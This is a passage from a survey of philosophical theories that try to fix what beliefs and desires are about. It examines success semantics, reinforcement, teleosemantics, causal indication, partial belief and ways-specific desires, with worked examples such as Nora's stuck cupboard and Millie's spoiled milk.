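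He deals with the force-fed cherry by slightly weakening the reinforcement condition, so that the taste need only *tend* to reinforce whatever the agent did to cause it. Prema did nothing to cause the taste, so there was nothing to reinforce, but if she had caused it by pressing a button, she would have become more likely to press the button again.

A closely related view begins with *sensory inclinations*, such as the urges that come with itches, hunger, thirst and pain. Their objects are internal states of the agent, such as the experience of drinking or the end of a pain. The first states to get their contents from these inclinations may be perceptions rather than beliefs. This makes it easier to apply the theory to animals such as voles, which presumably have itches but may not have beliefs about them.

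One objection is that experiences may themselves have content. If the taste of cherries represents something about the food in one's mouth, a theory that starts from tastes already presupposes content. Shojaeenejad replies that immediate desires could be for any state of the agent that the mechanism of reinforcement can detect directly, including states that don't represent anything. Alternatively, a separate theory could explain what experiences represent.

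Another objection is that a state can end a craving and reinforce behaviour without being what the craving was for. Suppose that a pill switches off Prema's craving for the taste of cherries, so she takes another the next time the craving bothers her. The theory seems to imply that she craved the effect of the pill. Shojaeenejad discusses disgusting videos that put a hungry person off food, and suggests that watching them becomes more likely only if the person also has some other desire, such as a desire to stop feeling hungry. He could similarly say that the pill fulfilled Prema's desire to be rid of her craving. But she takes the pill only when she has the craving, so the observer has to decide which of the two desires it fulfilled. It is hard to see how to do that without some idea of what each desire is for.

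Shojaeenejad builds up from immediate desires in levels. (He also says that true beliefs make success more likely, instead of guaranteeing it, but this makes no difference here.)

| What gets content | What fixes it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate desires | What would end them and tend to reinforce behaviour | To have a cherry-like taste |
| Level-1 beliefs | What would make actions fulfil immediate desires | That some juice in the fridge tastes of cherries |
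| Level-2 desires | What actions would bring about if level-1 beliefs were true | To have a bottle of such juice in the fridge |
| Level-2 beliefs | What would make actions fulfil desires of both levels | That the supermarket sells that brand |

Further levels follow in the same way. No desire gets its content from beliefs at its own level, so the explanation is not circular.

This may answer Chandler. Level-1 beliefs can combine with level-2 desires, but they get their contents only from immediate desires. In effect, the levels replace "any desire" with "any immediate desire", so the observer can start without knowing what the level-2 desires are for.

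But this is the weakened principle again, so it can give the same wrong answers. If immediate desires alone fix the content of Prema's belief about the tree, the belief is only that she can get a cherry-like taste by picking fruit from it. That might be accurate for a vole, whose beliefs about trees perhaps go no further, but it isn't accurate for Prema, because the same belief leads her to plant cuttings. The observer could move the belief to a higher level, where it also gets content from her desire about her great-grandchildren. But then it can't help to fix the content of that desire, which is Chandler's dilemma. So the levels work for agents whose simplest beliefs really are about how to get certain experiences, and whose other beliefs are separate states that come in later, but people's beliefs probably don't divide so neatly.

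Suppose two liquids would give Prema exactly the same experiences whatever she did with them. We could then exchange them throughout her beliefs and desires, as we exchanged apples and pears for Ada, without changing her immediate desires or anything built on them. The levels therefore give no basis for saying that she wants one liquid rather than the other. To want only one of them, she would presumably need thoughts about what causes her experiences, and it remains to be shown how such thoughts could get their contents from the levels below.

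### What desires are for, biologically

Papineau also starts with desires, but he considers their history. In *The Teleological Theory of Representation*, he says that a desire is for the result it has the biological purpose of producing. On his account, something has the purpose of doing B if it is there now because selection favoured things that did B. Hearts, for example, have the purpose of circulating blood because past hearts did so and were favoured as a result. Similarly, if people can form a certain desire because it led their ancestors to get warm, then it is a desire for warmth.

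Selection can occur through individual learning as well as through genes. A pigeon that has learned to press a bar presses it *in order to* get food, because getting food made it keep pressing. Learning can thus give purposes to desires that are not innate.

Once we have specified the purposes of desires, we can specify the purposes of beliefs. A belief's purpose is to help produce actions that will satisfy the agent's desires if a certain condition holds, and that condition is the belief's truth condition.

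Some beliefs seem useful precisely when they are false. Papineau considers the belief that one won't be injured in an unavoidable fight. Natural selection may have made people form this belief even when they are likely to be hurt, so that they don't flinch. If the belief's purpose is to be present when they will be hurt, its truth condition would seem to include their being hurt. Papineau replies that preventing people from flinching is a special purpose, added to the belief's normal purpose of helping them get what they want. He imagines Cuthbert Coward, who cares more about avoiding injury than about winning. If someone persuades Cuthbert that he won't be hurt, he may join the battle. This serves the special purpose, but he won't get what he wants unless the belief is true.

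Papineau thinks his theory covers cases that extinction and reinforcement do not. The desire for salted peanuts persists after it is fulfilled, and in cases of sour grapes, a desire disappears *because* the person can't fulfil it. As for reinforcement, he says he has often satisfied his desire for chocolate by going to the corner shop, but has never come to want to visit the shop for its own sake. He regards reinforcement as a fairly primitive way of producing behaviour. People can also learn that the shop sells chocolate and go there for that reason, so they don't need to desire the visit itself.

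Whyte claims only that people become more likely to use the same means when they next have the desire, not that they come to want the means for their own sake, so the corner shop isn't quite a counterexample. But suppose instead that Papineau already knew the shop sold chocolate and would have gone there next time anyway. Buying chocolate there today gets him what he wants without making him any more likely to go again. So even on the weaker reading, deliberate action can succeed without reinforcing anything.

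The best-known objection to the biological theory is that it denies desires to a being with no history. Suppose some molecules happen to form an exact physical copy of Prema, which walks to the cherry stall, pays and eats. According to Papineau's theory, the copy doesn't want cherries or anything else, because no process of selection produced its states. Many philosophers find this absurd. It also conflicts with Lewis's assumption that two people who are physically alike can't differ in what they want, at least if that assumption ignores their histories. Shojaeenejad thinks Whyte's theory has the advantage of avoiding this result, since cherries *would* end the copy's desire and reinforce its behaviour.

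Papineau accepts the result. He says he is proposing a scientific reduction, like the discovery of what liquids are, rather than analysing the everyday concept of desire. Scientists found that a liquid is matter whose molecules cohere without long-range order, which implies that glass is a liquid, although people had not thought of it as one. Similarly, a good theory of desire may overturn a few ordinary judgements.

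This reply requires evidence that the theory agrees with ordinary judgements in most other cases, and Papineau argues that it must. People who want ice-cream and act on true beliefs generally get ice-cream. Their brains differ physically, and so do the facts that make their beliefs true. For example, in one case the shop is open, and in another there is ice-cream within reach. He thinks it would be incredible for such different causes to lead to the same result unless some process had selected them for producing it. If he is right, we have reason to expect that desires for ice-cream have the purpose of getting ice-cream. But the argument is general, so an observer can't learn from it what purpose a particular unfamiliar desire has.

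Even when the history of a desire is known, there may be several purposes to choose from. A taste for sweet things presumably led people's ancestors to eat sweet things, get energy and have more children, and all of these results helped to preserve the taste. Papineau says the purpose peculiar to a desire is the result it makes us pursue whether or not we believe the result leads to anything further. For example, people still want chocolate after learning that it won't help them pass on their genes, so the desire is for chocolate, not descendants. This is a sensible way to choose, but it appeals to what people believe. If the observer needs to know those beliefs to identify the purpose, biology alone doesn't determine what the desire is for.

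Chandler's dilemma doesn't arise if every desire has its own purpose, because the observer can then work out all the desires before turning to beliefs. But giving Prema's great-grandchildren cherry trees can't be why her desire about them has survived, since they haven't been born. Perhaps her *ability* to form desires about descendants has a purpose, but that alone wouldn't show that this desire is for cherry trees rather than plum trees. Papineau could use recurring concepts here. If the same concept of a cherry occurs in her desire to eat cherries and in her desire about her great-grandchildren, the history of the first desire may settle what the concept contributes to the second. Without something like this, the observer has to rely on her beliefs to identify the desire, which brings back the dilemma.

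### What causes beliefs

Stalnaker works in the opposite direction. He compares beliefs to the rings of a tree, which under the right conditions indicate its age. Stanley reports that, for Stalnaker, someone believes that p if she is in a state that, under optimal conditions, she would be in only if p, and would be in because p or because of something that entails p. This state is a belief, and not just a sign like a tree ring, because it combines with desires to guide action.

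On this view, the fact that Ada can see the apple helps determine what her belief is about, which rules out the pear reading. The observer can then apply the rule to her desire and conclude that she wants the apple. The same approach can explain why Oscar on Earth is thinking about H₂O and not XYZ, since H₂O is what he has seen and drunk.

It also avoids Chandler's dilemma. If causes determine what beliefs are about, the observer can learn what Prema believes about the tree without first knowing all the desires that combine with this belief to produce action.

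The main difficulty is to say what optimal conditions are. Stanley quotes the philosopher Barry Loewer's requirement that a theory of this kind must specify the conditions without mentioning meanings, other beliefs or anything else that already has content. Ivo's bottle of vinegar shows why this is hard. If conditions are optimal whenever the light is good and Ivo's eyes are healthy, white vinegar can still fool him because it looks just like water. His state would then indicate only that the bottle contains a clear liquid. If we add that he must smell the bottle first, he will notice the vinegar. But we then need a reason to include smelling and not, say, a chemical test for minerals. The natural answer is that Ivo's belief is about water and not about mineral content, which assumes what we wanted to explain. Whyte had the same trouble with improvements in perception.

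A person's other beliefs can also stop her from recognizing what she sees. If Ada thinks the fruit in the bowl is wax, she can look straight at a real apple in perfect light without coming to believe that it is an apple. Optimal conditions must therefore exclude such misleading beliefs, and the theorist has to say which beliefs are misleading without mentioning what they are about.

Papineau doubts that the circumstances in which people form a belief are a good guide to its content. People are bad at judging sizes under water, and they may be biologically designed to expect to survive fights unhurt when they won't. He thinks a belief's content depends on its results, not its causes. Stalnaker could reply that swimming and fighting are not optimal conditions. That seems right, but the reply again depends on a list of optimal conditions that nobody has yet specified without presupposing content.

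Causes are also less helpful for beliefs about the future. Prema's belief that her cuttings will produce cherries in a hundred years can't be caused by those cherries. Stalnaker allows the cause to be something that *entails* what she believes, but facts about the cuttings alone don't entail that they will produce cherries, because those facts don't rule out a drought.

### What an interpreter would have to know

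These theories are about what makes it true that someone has a certain desire, but each also implies something about what an interpreter would have to find out to attribute it. In Papineau's example, a woman keeps returning to the same spot in a park, perhaps for the flowers, perhaps for the quiet.

If Whyte is right, the interpreter could experiment by providing flowers and noise on some days, and quiet without flowers on others. The interpreter would watch for what ends her desire to go there and makes her more likely to come back. But the interpreter would also need to know which mistakes matter. If plastic flowers satisfied her just as well, she might only want something pretty to look at, or she might want real flowers and be unable to tell the difference.

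Plastic flowers are no problem for an interpreter who starts from immediate desires, because the question is which experience ends the woman's desire. The interpreter then needs to know what she experiences as well as what she does. Her calm might come from the flowers one day and the quiet another, and her walk to the park may not show which. If she also hopes that the flowers will be there for other people after her death, the interpreter needs another way to discover that.

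According to Papineau, what the woman wants depends on which effect of her earlier visits kept the desire alive. The interpreter would need records of those visits, and she may not remember them well enough to help. An experiment today could mislead the interpreter if the flowers kept the desire going at first but quiet is now enough to end it.

An interpreter who follows Stalnaker can ignore how the agent's desire began, but has to know which conditions are optimal for her beliefs about the park and what causes those beliefs under such conditions. The interpreter could then identify the state she would be in if she believed the gardeners had dug up the flowers, and ask whether she would still go to the park.

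## When true beliefs do not bring success

An interpreter who knows what all of an agent's operative beliefs are about may still be unable to work out what the agent wants. Suppose Nora believes that there is tea in the cupboard, that the kettle works and that the water is running. Unknown to her, damp has made the cupboard door swell, and she can't open it. She gets no tea, although none of her beliefs is false.

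Robert Brandom used this kind of ignorance as an objection to Whyte in "Unsuccessful Semantics" (1994). As González de Prado Salas explains, Brandom thinks that an action typically has indefinitely many possible obstacles, and that it is implausible that people have a belief about each of them. Someone who correctly believes that she filled her flask with water may still go thirsty because the flask has a hole in it, the cap is stuck, or a wizard has cast a spell on it.

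Brandom directed his objection at Whyte's principle about belief, but it also affects Whyte's principle about desire. That principle requires that an action be guaranteed to bring about what the agent wants if her operative beliefs are true. In some of the worlds where Nora's operative beliefs are true, the cupboard door is swollen, so the principle excludes getting tea from the things she may want, even on days when the door opens easily. As with Hanna's biscuit, considering more belief states can't reverse the exclusion.

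### No-impediment beliefs

Whyte replies that Nora also believes that nothing will prevent her from getting her tea, which he calls a no-impediment belief. This belief is false when the door is stuck, so her failure is due to a false belief. If it and her other beliefs were all true, she would get tea.

Nanay points out that Whyte gives this belief two roles. It is supposed to help motivate Nora to act, and its truth is supposed to complete the guarantee of success. Nanay argues that Whyte's reply fails whichever role we use to define the belief.

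Suppose we define it as a belief that Nora needs in order to act. She wouldn't bother going to the cupboard if she thought she couldn't open it. But this implies only that she must not believe there is an obstacle. She needn't believe that there is none, and she may never have thought about the door at all. People also try things that they aren't sure will work. A man trying an old key in a lock may think only that it has a chance of turning, and this belief can be true even if he doesn't get in.

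We could instead define the no-impediment belief as whatever belief would guarantee success when added to the others. True beliefs would then guarantee success, but only by definition. Brandom says this saves Whyte's principle "only by trivializing it", since the enlarged set of beliefs entails that Nora will succeed, whatever content her beliefs about the tea and the kettle have.

A further problem arises if every action is based partly on the same no-impediment belief. On Whyte's account, the content of that belief would be whatever the success conditions of all those actions have in common. The success conditions of making tea, catching a train and writing a will have almost nothing in common. Shojaeenejad attributes this objection to Brandom and Hattiangadi.

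In 1997, Whyte responded that each action has its own no-impediment belief, in the form of a conditional. Nora's is that if there is tea in the cupboard, the kettle works, the water is running and she goes to make tea, then she will get tea. This belief has a definite content, and together with her other beliefs it guarantees success. Whyte also asked how the mere existence of the beliefs behind an action could be enough for it to succeed. Nanay and González de Prado Salas both think this question misreads Brandom, who was discussing the content of the beliefs, not the fact that someone holds them.

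Still, González de Prado Salas agrees with Whyte that the charge of triviality is hasty. Even if each application of the principle is trivial, we might learn what a belief is about by comparing several actions it helps cause.

This defence is less useful for finding out what someone wants. Like Hanna's belief about means, Nora's conditional belief already includes what she wants, so the interpreter can't identify the belief without knowing what she went to the cupboard for. Comparing more of her actions doesn't help, because each involves its own conditional belief.

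Whether something is an obstacle depends on what the agent wants, so if the interpreter listed the obstacles separately, without mentioning tea, the list would still depend on the agent's desire for tea. A stuck door is an obstacle for someone who wants tea, but it may be useful to someone who wants to exercise her arms.

### Implicit beliefs and boiling water

Jérôme Dokic and Pascal Engel try to make no-impediment beliefs less demanding. They suggest that if someone is intentionally doing something, she at least implicitly knows that nothing makes it impossible. For example, a woman drinking from a flask is in a position to know that the cap isn't stuck, even if she has never thought about the cap.

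González de Prado Salas replies that this covers only actions that succeed. The cupboard door Nora tugs at is stuck, so she can't know that it isn't. Dokic and Engel could explain her failure by a false belief only if she had a *false* implicit belief about the door, but their account provides only implicit knowledge.

They also suggest that people perceive objects as offering possibilities for action. The door looks to Nora as if she can open it, and her surprise when she can't suggests that she misperceived it. This might work for the door example, but Shojaeenejad doubts that it works for everything that could go wrong. The location of a shop, for instance, doesn't look as if it will lead to bread.

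González de Prado Salas argues that there would be a problem even if people did represent the absence of every obstacle. Suppose a cook puts pasta in a pot because she believes the water is boiling, but the pasta is rotten and the meal fails. To separate her belief about the water from the assumption that the pasta is good, we can consider something else she might do because of the same belief, such as using the water to calibrate a thermometer to 100°C. Rotten pasta wouldn't affect the calibration, but salt in the water would, since it raises the boiling point. Salt doesn't spoil the pasta, so comparing the two actions seems to remove both the condition that the pasta is good and the condition that the water is unsalted.

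However, very low air pressure or someone knocking over the pot would spoil both actions. We could remove these conditions by considering further actions, but there may always be another obstacle common to all the actions considered so far. Any agent's dispositions are also limited. González de Prado Salas mentions people in the eleventh century, who had beliefs about chairs but perhaps no dispositions to do anything with chairs without gravity. Small children and animals have even fewer dispositions that could help.

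González de Prado Salas concludes that the success of actions may at best determine the truth conditions of whole sets of representations, including an indefinite number of assumptions about obstacles. That would be enough for the rule about desire, which uses only whole sets. But an interpreter who has only Nora's actions as evidence must also work out what her individual beliefs are about. He thinks nobody has shown how to complete this step.

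### Acting without certainty

The man with the old key acts on a partial belief, one held with less than complete confidence. *Success Semantics and Partial Belief* (Tang 2014) gives an example in which partial belief causes trouble even though nothing unforeseen happens. Ida believes some proposition p to degree 0.5, so she thinks it is as likely to be true as false. Someone offers her a bet that pays $500 if p is false and costs her nothing if p is true. She wants money, so she accepts.

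Ida is guaranteed to get her money if p is false, so Whyte's principle makes her partial belief that p look like a belief that p is false. The rule for desires gives an equally bad result. If the interpreter supposes that p is true, Ida wins nothing, so winning the money isn't among the things she may want. She also believes to degree 0.5 that p is false, but the interpreter can't suppose that both beliefs are true, because there is no world in which they are.

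It doesn't help to consider only beliefs that the agent thinks more likely true than false. In *Intentionality and Partial Belief*, Tang describes a creature that is 0.7 confident that there is food on its right but goes left, because any food on the left would be much better. Suppose there is food on exactly one side, worth 10 to the creature if it is on the right and 30 if it is on the left. Going right has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 = 7, and going left 0.3 × 30 = 9. An interpreter who supposes that the food is on the right will see the creature walk away from it, and may conclude that the creature is avoiding food. If its confidence rose to 0.8, the expected values would be 8 and 6, and it would go right.

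Whyte replies that his principle applies directly only to full belief, by which he means certainty. He says that a partial belief is about whatever would be enough for success if the belief were full. Tang says that Papineau, Dokic and Engel accept this reply.

Tang has two objections to the reply. First, it may not make sense to suppose that a partial belief is a full belief. A state of 0.7 confidence has that strength essentially, so there is no possible world in which that same state is one of certainty. Perhaps Whyte could describe the state in a way that leaves its strength open, much as we can say that a dim lamp could have been bright. But then Tang's second objection applies. Ida could be certain of many things, and we need to know which certainty her partial belief would have become. The natural answer, that it is the one with the same content, presupposes the content of the partial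 belief, which is what Whyte was trying to explain.

This second objection is much less serious for an interpreter who already knows what Ida's beliefs are about and only wants to know what she desires. The interpreter can ask what Ida would do if she were certain that p, without asking what would become of her present state. If she were certain that p, she would choose a bet that pays $500 if p is true over one that pays $500 if p is false. If she were certain that p is false, she would choose the other bet. In both cases she gets $500 if she is right, so the money is a candidate for what she wants. A simpler test would be to offer her $500 and see whether she takes it.

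If the rule is restricted to full belief, the interpreter can therefore still draw sensible conclusions about what Ida wants. But people are rarely certain of everything relevant to what they are doing, so the interpreter must often rely on what they would do in states of mind they are never in. The interpreter also has to ignore risky choices, which are often good evidence of how much people want things.

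The restriction doesn't solve the problem of the swollen door. Nora may be certain about the tea, the kettle and the water. If she is also certain that going to the cupboard will get her tea, that belief is false and the rule works. But this belief, like Whyte's conditional, already mentions what she wants.

### Making the outcome more likely

Perhaps it is a mistake to require that true beliefs guarantee success. Shojaeenejad proposes that a desire is for an outcome O if it combines with the agent's beliefs to cause behaviour that would make O *more probable* if those beliefs were true. This condition does not apply to the immediate desires with which his theory begins. Going to the cupboard makes it more likely that Nora will get tea, even though some cupboard doors stick. Tea therefore counts again as an object of her desire, and nobody has to attribute to her a belief about every possible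 obstacle.

In assigning the probabilities, the interpreter must consider the range of worlds in which Nora's beliefs are true, and give some weight to those where the door opens. If the probabilities took account of every actual fact, including that the door is stuck, going to the cupboard would not raise her chances of getting tea. Stalnaker's phrase "would tend to bring it about" presumably requires the interpreter to do something similar.

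But Shojaeenejad's version, like Stalnaker's, counts some side effects as desired, such as Nora's burning her tongue, which requiring a guarantee would exclude. The interpreter could try to exclude them by requiring a large increase in probability, but a threshold high enough to exclude the burnt tongue would also exclude winning the lottery, which people who buy tickets generally want. Buying a ticket increases someone's chance of winning by far less than making tea increases Nora's chance of burning her tongue.

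More peculiar outcomes also count as desired. Suppose Nora doesn't care whether it is raining in Lisbon, and rain there has no effect on whether she gets tea. If her trip to the cupboard makes her more likely to drink tea, it also makes her more likely to drink tea while it is raining in Lisbon, as long as there is some chance of rain there.

The interpreter can rule out these outcomes by considering other belief states. If Nora thought that the tea would be lukewarm, or that Lisbon was dry, she would still go to the cupboard. If those beliefs were true, her trip wouldn't make a burnt tongue or rain in Lisbon any more likely. But they are not operative beliefs, since she would do the same thing without them. The interpreter must therefore suppose *all* her beliefs true, as Stalnaker does, and not just her operative ones, as Whyte does. Otherwise, the worlds the interpreter considers will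 still include some where the tea is scalding and Lisbon is wet.

The probabilistic version is the most useful of these fallback positions for finding out what someone wants. It may well allow an interpreter to conclude that Nora wants tea, provided the interpreter knows nearly everything she believes and can say what she would do if she believed otherwise.

### States that guide movement

Nanay also replaces the guarantee with an increase in probability, but he thinks this isn't enough to save success semantics as a theory of belief. The truth of Nora's belief that there is tea in the cupboard makes her more likely to succeed only if her other beliefs don't mislead her. Nanay calls this raising the probability in the weak sense. In the strong sense, a correct representation makes success more likely *whatever else* is in the agent's mind.

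He finds this stronger connection in what he calls pragmatic representations, the mental states that immediately precede and guide bodily actions. To pick up an apple, a person has to represent its location, size and weight, or she won't know where to reach, how wide to open her hand or how hard to lift. If she represents these correctly, she is more likely to succeed, though she could still fail, for example if the apple explodes when she touches it.

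According to Nanay, pragmatic representations are not beliefs. In a demonstration he describes, people throw a basketball while wearing goggles that shift everything they see to the left. They miss at first, but learn to throw accurately. When they take the goggles off, they miss again until they relearn the throw. Nanay says that the representation guiding the throw changes as they relearn it, while their beliefs about where the basket is and the way it looks to them stay the same. He also cites experiments in which a visual illusion makes one of two equal-sized poker chips look larger, but has little effect on how wide people open their fingers to pick it up. Other researchers have questioned the conditions of those experiments.

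Nanay proposes that a pragmatic representation is correct in whatever conditions raise the probability, in the strong sense, that the action it immediately precedes will succeed. But the representation behind grasping an apple also makes the person more likely to succeed in reaching for it. Nanay therefore adds that the action must not be a proper part of another action that the representation makes more likely to succeed. Reaching is part of grasping, so the relevant action is grasping. Lifting the apple isn't relevant, because someone with the wrong idea about how to lift apples may grasp one perfectly and still fail to lift it.

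An interpreter could learn little about desires from this. Nanay imagines that Judy wants to slap Archibald Leach, better known as Cary Grant. The movement is the same whichever name Judy has in mind, so Nanay accepts that the pragmatic representation is the same too. It represents the position of a face and its distance from her hand, but not whose face it is. The interpreter can conclude that Judy was trying to hit that face. Whether she wanted to slap Leach in particular, or any film star within reach, depends on other states that Nanay leaves to a different theory. Similarly, the interpreter can conclude that Nora was trying to grasp the cupboard handle, but not that she wanted tea.

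Nanay intends his theory to be modest. He points out that people need pragmatic representations whenever they act, and that animals need them to chase prey or run away from predators. But González de Prado Salas argues that the theory doesn't succeed even for animals. He imagines a frog that represents a flying target as being at a certain point and shoots its tongue at that point. Many conditions would make the frog more likely to catch the target:

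| Condition | Why it makes a catch more likely |
|---|---|
| The target is in the northern hemisphere, where the frog is | A target in the southern hemisphere is out of reach |
| The target is on the frog's right, where the frog is aiming | A target on its left would be safe |
| The target is slightly to the right of the point the frog is aiming at | The tongue may go slightly off course and hit it, whereas otherwise the target could be almost anywhere |
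| The target is exactly where the frog is aiming, and there is no wind or falling leaf | Nothing deflects or blocks the tongue |

None of these is what the frog represents, but they all pass Nanay's test. We can't solve the problem by choosing the condition that makes success *most* likely, because that condition would exclude wind, falling leaves and every other obstacle. It would then guarantee success, as in Whyte's version. The most helpful condition can also be too precise. If a frog represents its target only as being somewhere in a certain region, and tends to aim at the middle, it is most likely to succeed if the target is exactly in the middle.

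Nanay could say that the right condition is the one that makes success most likely in normal circumstances, when nothing interferes. González de Prado Salas replies that this doesn't help with the frog that aims at the middle of a region. Nanay would also have to say which circumstances are normal without relying on what the frog represents. If he could do that, he could say that true representations guarantee success in normal circumstances, and he wouldn't need probabilities.

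### Explaining successes

Blackburn gives up the claim that truth is enough for success, and claims only that it is *necessary* for success that isn't accidental. On his version, part of a mental representation refers to a thing if, when actions based on the representation succeed, they typically do so at least partly because of something about that thing. The swollen door is not a counterexample, because Nora didn't succeed. When she does get tea, it is partly because of something about the tea in the cupboard.

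González de Prado Salas objects that successes also depend on the absence of obstacles. Whether a bird catches an insect depends on both where the insect is and the state of the atmosphere, and every action the bird bases on its representation of the insect may depend on the same atmospheric conditions. One could reply that the atmosphere isn't part of the explanation of the bird's success, but González de Prado Salas doubts that there is a principled way to decide how complete the explanation must be. Someone interested in aerodynamics, for example, may well include the atmosphere.

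Blackburn's version poses a more basic problem for an interpreter who wants to know what Nora desires, because it applies only to actions that succeed. On Monday she opens the cupboard and takes out the tea, and on Tuesday she tugs at the stuck door until her arms are tired. The interpreter can't tell which action succeeded without already knowing whether she wanted tea or exercise.

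## When the rule returns the wrong desire

The rule can attribute the wrong desire even when nothing obstructs the agent's action and the interpreter knows exactly what the agent believes. The interpreter can avoid some of these mistakes by considering more belief states. Other mistakes give reason to doubt that desires are dispositions to act.

### Side effects the agent expects

Ines practises the trumpet every evening, although she knows it wakes the man next door. If all her beliefs are true, she will get some practice and he will wake up, so Stalnaker's version of the rule lists both as things she may want. To answer Chandler's worry about unwanted results, the interpreter has to consider what Ines would do if she had different beliefs about the neighbour.

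| What Ines believes | If she wants to practise | If she wants to wake him | If she wants to do both at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playing will wake him | Plays | Plays | Plays |
| He is away this week | Plays | Leaves the trumpet alone | Leaves the trumpet alone |
| He sleeps through the trumpet but not through banging on the wall | Plays | Bangs on the wall | Plays and bangs on the wall |

If she plays even when she thinks he is away, the interpreter can rule out the desire to wake him, because there are now worlds in which her beliefs are true and nobody wakes up. The interpreter can use the same row to rule out the desire to do both at once.

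This test requires a belief state in which Ines expects to practise without the side effect. Suppose she is convinced that practising always makes her lips sore, whatever mouthpiece she uses. She doesn't want sore lips alone, because she could get them by rubbing her lips with a rough towel and she isn't disposed to do that. But she might want practice that hurts, perhaps because she takes soreness as proof of hard work. While she holds this conviction, her actions may not show whether she wants practice or painful practice. The interpreter has to know what she would do if she came to believe that a mouthpiece could be painless, and she may never have considered that possibility.

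The problem matters less when the action necessarily has the side effect. Practising takes time, so time passes in every possible world in which Ines practises. If an interpreter treats contents as sets of worlds, the desire to practise and the desire to practise while time passes have the same content, and the interpreter doesn't have to choose between them.

### Milk, but not spoiled milk

An interpreter can also attribute a desire that is too easy to satisfy. Millie, who says that she wants to drink milk, isn't disposed to drink the spoiled milk in her refrigerator. Grant and Phillips-Brown argue about her from three premises, the first of which applies a general principle that they call the Satisfaction–Disposition Principle:

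1. If Millie has a desire that would be satisfied in exactly the worlds where she drinks milk, then she is disposed to do whatever she thinks will lead to her drinking milk.
2. Millie wants to drink milk.
3. There is something that Millie thinks will lead to her drinking milk but that she isn't disposed to do, namely drink the spoiled milk.

It follows from 1 and 3 that Millie has no desire that just any drink of milk would satisfy. Together with 2, this means that someone can want to drink milk without having such a desire. Grant and Phillips-Brown call desires like hers ways-specific, because only certain ways of drinking milk would satisfy them.

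Premise 1 needs the word "exactly". Suppose that Millie's desire would be satisfied in exactly the worlds where she drinks fresh milk. In all those worlds, it is also true that she drinks fresh milk or sprains her ankle. If the principle covered everything true in all those worlds, she would be disposed to do whatever she believes will make that disjunction true, including spraining her ankle. If the principle instead covered everything sufficient to satisfy her desire, she would be disposed to drink fresh milk and poison her mother, since doing both would also satisfy it.

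Someone might reject premise 2 and say Millie is speaking loosely. Grant and Phillips-Brown contrast her with Brigitte, who lives just outside Paris but tells people in London that she lives in Paris. If someone points out where the city limits are, Brigitte has to take back what she said. Millie doesn't have to take anything back when someone points out that she wants fresh milk. She is more like Yannick, who lives in the Marais, a district of Paris, and says he lives in Paris. He could have been more specific, but what he said is true.

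The philosopher David Braun distinguishes what a speaker says from what she asserts, which suggests another way to reject premise 2. A teacher who says "I want everyone to arrive on time" may strictly be saying something false about everyone in the universe while asserting something true about her students. Perhaps Millie says something false about milk and asserts something true about fresh milk. Grant and Phillips-Brown reply that the teacher, like Brigitte, would have to back down if someone insisted that she didn't want *everyone* to arrive on time, whereas Millie wouldn't have to back down if similarly challenged.

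Those who reject premise 3 compare Millie with Portia, whose fear of ruin keeps her from buying the Porsche she wants. Grant and Phillips-Brown answer that Portia is ambivalent, since the speed and her friends' envy attract her but the cost repels her. Millie finds nothing attractive in sour, lumpy milk, so it is hard to see why she would be disposed to drink it.

An interpreter could test this explanation for Portia by giving her enough money that a Porsche wouldn't ruin her. The test works badly for Millie, because if the milk were no longer sour or lumpy, it would attract her for the same reasons as fresh milk. Grant and Phillips-Brown have a better example. Trina's neighbour has put up a full-size plastic copy of Michelangelo's *David*, and she wants to have a tree planted by the end of the day to block her view of it. She believes only bonsais are available, and she doesn't try to have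 one planted. If someone offered to plant a bonsai for her in an out-of-the-way corner, she wouldn't care. So a contrary desire can't explain why she does nothing.

Trina seems to want a tree only as a means of hiding the statue, so she isn't disposed to plant one that won't hide it. This is not an objection to Grant and Phillips-Brown, because it explains why only some trees would satisfy her, which is what they set out to show.

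They also defend premise 1 against two objections. The first is that people are disposed to do what they expect to make them *feel* satisfied, so Millie's dispositions show only what she expects to enjoy. But a man may work to make his name live on after his death, knowing he won't be there to enjoy it and that merely trying gives him no satisfaction. The second objection is that people may lack the relevant disposition because they are unaware of a desire or confused about their beliefs. Grant and Phillips-Brown reply that we can suppose Millie has no such problem.

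They conclude that wanting p doesn't imply being disposed to do what one believes will bring about p, and they cite Stalnaker as holding something like the view they reject. But their argument weakens the counterfactual analysis less than this suggests. Millie's dispositions still show what would satisfy her, as long as the interpreter considers the milk she would refuse as well as the milk she would drink. They are wrong to assume that the content identified this way must match her words.

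If the agent turns down some way of realising a content and no competing desire explains why, that is a sign that the content is too broad, and the interpreter should narrow it. Grant and Phillips-Brown don't say how far to narrow it, and there may be no obvious place to stop, since Millie would presumably also refuse fresh milk at boiling point. The interpreter also can't turn a narrow content back into an ordinary report just by leaving out details, because someone who wants to die quickly doesn't necessarily want to die.

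### Outcomes that occur in the same worlds

Narrowing a content can't help if what the agent wants and what she doesn't want occur in the same possible worlds. Clara collects books by Mark Twain and doesn't know that his real name was Samuel Clemens. She buys a book that she thinks is by Twain and leaves another on the shelf because the bookseller says it is by Clemens. Twain and Clemens are the same man, so on Stalnaker's view there is no possible world in which Twain wrote a book and Clemens didn't. The rule therefore assigns the same content to a desire for a book by Twain and a desire for a book by Clemens, although Clara's behaviour distinguishes them.

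Stalnaker accepts this result for two reasons, which Stanley explains. The first is that beliefs indicate facts, much as tree rings do, and Stalnaker holds that whatever indicates a fact also indicates any necessarily equivalent fact. The second concerns the role of belief and desire in action. Someone deciding what to do needs to distinguish between ways the world might be. Stalnaker thinks that how she represents them isn't essential, so the contents of her beliefs and desires don't need to reflect it.

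Stalnaker explains cases like Clara's as ignorance about words. Clara can't rule out worlds in which "Samuel Clemens" is the name of some other, minor writer. The content of her belief that the book is by Clemens is then roughly the set of worlds in which the sentence "The book is by Clemens" is true as people in that world use it. Stalnaker calls this kind of content a diagonal proposition. It makes the rule work again, because in the worlds where Clara's beliefs are true, the book on the shelf is by a minor writer, and she doesn't miss out on a book by Twain by leaving it there.

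The explanation is less natural when people can be ignorant of a fact without knowing the words for it. Hesperus, the evening star, and Phosphorus, the morning star, are both the planet Venus. Stalnaker admits that someone could be ignorant of this without knowing either name. But he thinks he is entitled to reinterpret such examples because he has an independent argument that contents are sets of possible worlds.

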